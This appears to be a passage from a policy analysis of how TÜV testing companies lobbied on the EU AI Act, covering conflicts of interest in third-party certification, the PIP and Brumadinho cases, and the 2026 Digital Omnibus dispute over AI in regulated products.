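The largest members also have their own entries in the Lobbyregister. TÜV Rheinland declared €300,001 to €310,000 in lobbying expenses for 2025 but no full-time lobbying posts. Its only named lobbyist, chief executive Michael Fübi, lobbies mostly for associations, though the company says that in rare cases this work is hard to separate from the chief executive's job.

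TÜV SÜD declared lobbying costs of €390,001 to €400,000, six full-time posts and 27 people who lobby directly in the Lobbyregister. None of the three legislative files it listed is about AI, which suggests that it leaves that subject to the TÜV-Verband. Adding these sums to the TÜV-Verband's spending could count some money twice, because a company's lobbying costs may include its membership fees.

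TÜV Rheinland's Lobbyregister entry on the Digital Omnibus shows how closely the company and the association work together. It has the same title as the association's entry, and its description ends by naming the TÜV-Verband, not TÜV Rheinland, as the organisation that wants clear rules on designation, tests of general-purpose models, sandboxes and documentation. Someone evidently reused the association's text. This isn't improper, but politicians who hear the same demand from both shouldn't count it as two independent opinions.

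In its other entries, TÜV Rheinland also wants a role for independent testers in the unrelated fields of carbon storage, repair shops and companies' sustainability reports. For sustainability reports, it explicitly calls for opening up the audit market. Because the company recommends independent testing almost everywhere, its recommendation for AI gives lawmakers little information. TÜV Rheinland also lobbies for faster and less bureaucratic accreditation. Slow procedures are a problem, but accreditation is one of the main checks on the TÜV companies.

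### The client chooses and pays the tester

The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and can usually switch to another. Two disasters involving TÜV companies show how such arrangements can fail.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. In March 2010 the French authorities found that it had been filling them with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body since 1997, had audited the manufacturer's quality system and issued the certificates it needed to sell the implants in Europe.

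TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that PIP had deceived it. TÜV Rheinland's job was to audit the quality system and the documents, not to test implants, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. A court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud in December 2013.

The courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's own responsibility. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in November 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in July 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in October 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but only from September 2006. In a German case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine products, though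 it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed the patient's claim in June 2017.

The PIP case shows how little assurance a certificate may give when the tester mainly checks files and announces its visits, though it doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland went easy on a paying client. The EU has since required unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies provides for periodic audits but doesn't require unannounced ones, so a provider could prepare a tidy set of documents and test data in advance.

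On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable in 2018. The evidence of client pressure is more direct in this case. According to press reports from February 2019, a TÜV SÜD engineer told Brazilian police of feeling pressured by Vale to sign the declaration, with future contracts at stake.

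Brazilian state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in January 2020, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged TÜV SÜD and the dam's operator, Vale, with environmental crimes. The case later moved to the federal courts, which had not reached a verdict by mid-2025. In Munich, the municipality of Brumadinho and relatives of a victim sued TÜV SÜD for damages, and the regional court held a hearing in September 2021. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse, arguing that the declarations complied with Brazilian rules and that the operator was responsible for the dam's safety. Vale was paying for a judgment on its own dam, so the conflict of interest was much the same as in an assessment under EU product law.

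Besides accreditation and state supervision, the TÜV companies can cite their liability to people injured by products as a safeguard. In February 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. These safeguards are real, but they often work slowly. In the PIP case, French courts were still considering liability eleven years after the authorities discovered the fraud. TÜV Rheinland remains a notified body for medical devices.

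Advising clients creates another conflict of interest. TÜV SÜD sells training and gap assessments alongside its voluntary certificate, and in December 2024 it was the lead investor in AIQURIS, a Singapore venture that helps companies qualify and integrate AI systems (TÜV SÜD, 2024). Article 31 of the AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence. If TÜV SÜD becomes a notified body, the authorities will have to check that it isn't assessing systems its own group helped prepare.

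The best reply is that self-assessment has a stronger conflict of interest. A provider that fails its own product loses the product's sales, while a notified body that fails it risks losing one client among thousands and has a reputation to protect. Self-assessment wouldn't have stopped PIP, whose management was committing the fraud. An outside tester at least has a chance of noticing a problem, provided that customers and authorities don't stop checking because it has issued a certificate.

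Lawmakers could also reduce the conflict of interest without giving up third-party testing. An authority could assign each provider a notified body and pay that body from a fund that all providers finance. The testers would have less reason to please the companies they assess, but providers could no longer choose a specialist or avoid a slow tester.

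## The 2026 dispute over AI in machines, medical devices and other products

Under the 2024 Act, notified bodies assess only some biometric systems and AI in products such as machines, lifts and medical devices. In early 2026 the European Parliament wanted the Act to stop applying directly to these products. The TÜV-Verband campaigned against this, and the final law came close to what it wanted, except on machinery.

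### What a sector exit would change

The Digital Omnibus on AI prompted the dispute. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, mainly to postpone duties for which standards and authorities weren't ready. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A contained twelve, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment.

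High-risk AI in a Section A product must meet the requirements of both the Act and the product law. For example, the manufacturer must check the training data for bias, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the system. If a notified body assesses the product, it checks both sets of requirements in the same procedure.

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to Section B products. According to the Act's recitals, the laws covering these products are expected to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". A sector exit would have moved the Section A laws to Section B.

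For example, after a sector exit, a notified body would still have checked under the Medical Devices Regulation whether software for detecting skin cancer in photographs was safe and performed as claimed. But no rule would have explicitly required the manufacturer to examine whether the training photographs included enough people with dark skin until one was added to medical device law.

According to the TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits*, Parliament assumed that the product laws already regulated AI well enough, while the Commission and the Council disagreed. The AI.Lab also complained that Parliament had announced AI rules for each sector in its text without obliging anyone to write them. The AI.Lab was a party to the dispute, so its summary may present Parliament's reasoning unfavourably.

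### The association's campaign

According to the Lobbyregister, the association sent two papers to the Chancellery, four federal ministries and members of the Bundestag. It sent the first, an 11-page statement (register number SG2603300009), on 20 February 2026 and the second, an open letter, on 11 March. The health ministry, which is responsible for medical devices, is not listed as a recipient of either.

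In the same register entry, the association asks for workable procedures for designating notified bodies, a quick build-up of national testing and supervision, and no loss of consumer protection. It also wants clear rules on testing general-purpose models. That subject has little to do with physical products, but the association has pursued it since 2023.

In June its competitor DEKRA filed an entry in the Lobbyregister with the same title and much of the same wording, as TÜV Rheinland had already done. The testing companies compete for customers but wanted much the same from this law.

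The open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), had nine signatories. Three came from the testing business: the TÜV-Verband, the TÜV AI.Lab and DEKRA. A fourth, ForHumanity, writes criteria for auditing AI. The others were The Future Society, ALLAI, the Open Knowledge Foundation, the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions.

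The signatories argued that a sector exit would create more bureaucracy, because lawmakers would have to develop separate AI requirements for each kind of product, with different timetables and test procedures. They also warned that most product laws lacked rules on AI, and that a patchwork of rules would weaken Europe against the United States and China. They instead wanted guidelines on how the Act and the product laws fit together.

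The letter contains no demand for third-party testing. This probably made it easier for civil society groups to sign, but their signatures therefore don't support the association's wider demand for more notified bodies. The signatories also list automated decision-making among the areas where faulty AI can do harm, but this is a weak example because most high-risk systems of this kind fall under Annex III, which a sector exit would not have changed.

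### The AI.Lab's count of the product laws

The letter's claim about missing rules matches the AI.Lab's paper from the same month. The AI.Lab checked whether each of the twelve laws in Section A mentioned AI, self-evolving systems, autonomous systems or similar concepts, and then judged how far each law dealt with the risks particular to AI. It found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of them.

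The exception was the Machinery Regulation, which contains rules for machines whose behaviour evolves by itself. These machines must, for instance, stay within defined limits, record safety-related decisions and allow correction. The regulation also has some rules for autonomous mobile machines. The AI.Lab pointed out that these rules do not cover many systems in use, such as a stationary machine with a model that has stopped learning.

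Anyone can check this count by reading the laws, and it is the best evidence in the association's campaign. It also shows that lawmakers sometimes left AI out on purpose. The recitals of the new Toy Safety Regulation refer manufacturers to the AI Act for toys that contain AI. If toys had moved to Section B, the toy law would have pointed to requirements that no longer applied directly. (The AI.Lab is a little careless here. It writes that the regulation doesn't mention AI and then cites the recitals that do.)

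However, the AI.Lab acknowledges that the two laws on medical devices and diagnostics contain general requirements for software design, risk management and performance. A tumour detector that misses tumours fails these requirements whether or not it uses machine learning. The AI.Lab's phrase "complete deregulation" of AI in these sectors is therefore an exaggeration. A sector exit would have removed specific duties on data, transparency and human oversight, but left the general duty to sell a safe product.

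The forecast of a 5-to-10-year gap is a guess. The AI.Lab assumed that lawmakers would start amending the product laws right after the Omnibus, finish in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and make the new rules binding in the early to mid-2030s. It called this the best case. EU legislation is often slow, so the end date is plausible.

The AI.Lab seems to have overstated the length of the gap by counting from 2026. The Act's requirements for these products were due to apply only from August 2027, and the Omnibus was about to postpone them to August 2028. Counting from then, the same assumptions give a gap of roughly two to seven years. The forecast also assumes that every change would need a full legislative procedure, but the final law provided a quicker way for machinery.

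The prediction of twelve conflicting sets of rules is uncertain for a similar reason. Lawmakers could have copied the same requirements into every product law, although Parliament's proposal, as the AI.Lab describes it, did not oblige them to.

### The opposing case and the view from workplace safety

The TÜV-Verband was campaigning against its own umbrella organisation, the Federation of German Industries (BDI), which wanted the sector exit. BDI's position paper, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from 23 February, sixteen days before the open letter. It listed merging Sections A and B, on Section B's model, among the changes missing from the Commission's proposal.

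BDI wanted to add AI requirements to the product laws step by step, so that manufacturers would not face two possibly contradictory sets of standards. It also wanted to bar these laws from going beyond the AI Act. This would have limited the patchwork that the letter warned of, but BDI proposed no deadline for the new requirements.

BDI's practical complaint was about the time needed to adopt standards. It expected companies to depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and said that adopting even one usually takes at least 12 months, so it asked for a 24-month delay for all high-risk systems. This complaint is convincing, but it supports a delay more than a sector exit, since standards for AI in lifts would take time to write under either section.

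BDI also warned that notified bodies for cars, machinery and medical devices were already working at capacity. Cars are a poor example because they had always been in Section B. The concern is fair for machinery and medical devices, though BDI's plan would eventually have had the same notified bodies check AI requirements.

A third German view came from the Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN), which brings together employers, unions, the federal and state governments and the statutory accident insurers. In *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), KAN insisted that the AI Act keep its strict requirements and welcomed the Commission's plan to include the manufacturer's quality management for AI in the assessment of Section A products. It did not discuss the sector exit, but the plan only makes sense for products that stay in Section A.

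KAN also objected to giving Annex I products a later start date than Annex III systems, because manufacturers of Annex I products had known about the Act since 2024 and already had experience with EU product rules. KAN's view is useful because both employers and unions belong to it, although the accident insurers run their own testing bodies.

### What the testing companies stood to lose

AI in a product is high-risk only if the product already needs third-party testing. A notified body that assesses a pacemaker would therefore still have assessed it after a sector exit, but would have lost the additional work on AI, such as examining the training data and the manufacturer's quality management for AI.

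Nobody has published a price for this work. At the Commission's 2021 forecast of €3,000 to €7,500 per assessment, AI checks on 1,000 products would bring in €3 million to €7.5 million for all of Europe's notified bodies combined. A sector exit would have meant less extra work for the TÜV companies for some years, and less return on the AI expertise they were building. Some of the income would have come back once the product laws had their own AI requirements.

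They might also have missed out on some new customers. Some product laws let manufacturers do without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. For products with high-risk AI, Article 43(3) of the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for AI. Until these exist, a toy maker that used to assess its own products would have to hire a notified body for a toy with high-risk AI. A sector exit would have spared it that expense.

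### What the regulation changed

Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply. The Commission had proposed a flexible delay that it could end early, but the final version set fixed dates. It delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. BDI got the fixed dates it wanted, but the delays were shorter than the 24 months it had sought. The law also did not include the common date that KAN wanted.

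Only machinery moved to Section B, and the other eleven laws stayed in Section A, according to the German text of the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, describes the effect as excluding machinery from the Act's technical obligations.

The regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation, through which the obligations are supposed to return. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, and apply from 2 August 2028, the same day as for other Annex I products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the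 AI Act.

This answers the AI.Lab's main objection to Parliament's plan, because the Commission must now act by a set date. If it does, there will be no gap for machinery. That isn't certain, given how late the standards and national authorities have been.

For the eleven laws that stayed, the Commission can waive individual duties where a product law already protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and there should be few of them if the AI.Lab's count is right.

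The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also doesn't qualify as high-risk if it needs third-party testing only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Both changes will probably leave notified bodies with fewer high-risk systems to assess.

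Under the transition rule, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without an AI assessment as long as the design stays the same. This gives a company with a medical device almost ready in early 2028 a good reason to sell the first unit before the start date.

| What the association asked for | What the regulation contains |
|---|---|
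| All Section A products stay there | Eleven of the twelve laws stay. Machinery moves to Section B. |
| Guidelines on how the Act and the product laws fit together | The Commission must publish them by 1 August 2027. |
| Workable designation of notified bodies | One application covers several product laws. A joint procedure with a product law is available only where that law provides for one. |
| Clear rules on tests of general-purpose models | No notified-body tests of models. The Commission is responsible for third-party assessments of AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. |

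Designation became easier, though less so than the testing companies and BDI had hoped. Like TÜV Rheinland, BDI had asked that existing notified bodies only need to prove the additional AI skills. The regulation lets them reuse their old documents, but they still have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of technology codes, which BDI had wanted to delete, also defines which technologies each body may assess, from systems that process text to agentic AI.

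In the meantime, a body designated under one of the eleven product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products if the authorities have already checked its independence and competence. The recitals limit this power to 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would end about six months before the requirements for these products apply, so it mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. To do the compulsory assessments from August 2028, a notified body needs its new designation by then.

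### Germany's implementing law

Member states are responsible for designation, so the German testing companies also depend on the KI-MIG. The draft gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur. In its statement of 19 February, *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German AI Association welcomed the coordination and competence centre planned at the agency because it would give companies, especially start-ups, a clear point of contact. The association also asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy.

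The TÜV-Verband was more concerned with speed. On 10 July, two days after the Omnibus was signed, it called for quick notification procedures. A slow start would hurt both manufacturers waiting for certificates and the association's members, whose competitors DEKRA and BSI already had Dutch accreditation.

The KI-MIG appears to have taken effect at the end of July 2026, when the Bundesnetzagentur took up its new role. From then, German testing companies had 18 months to apply for designation.
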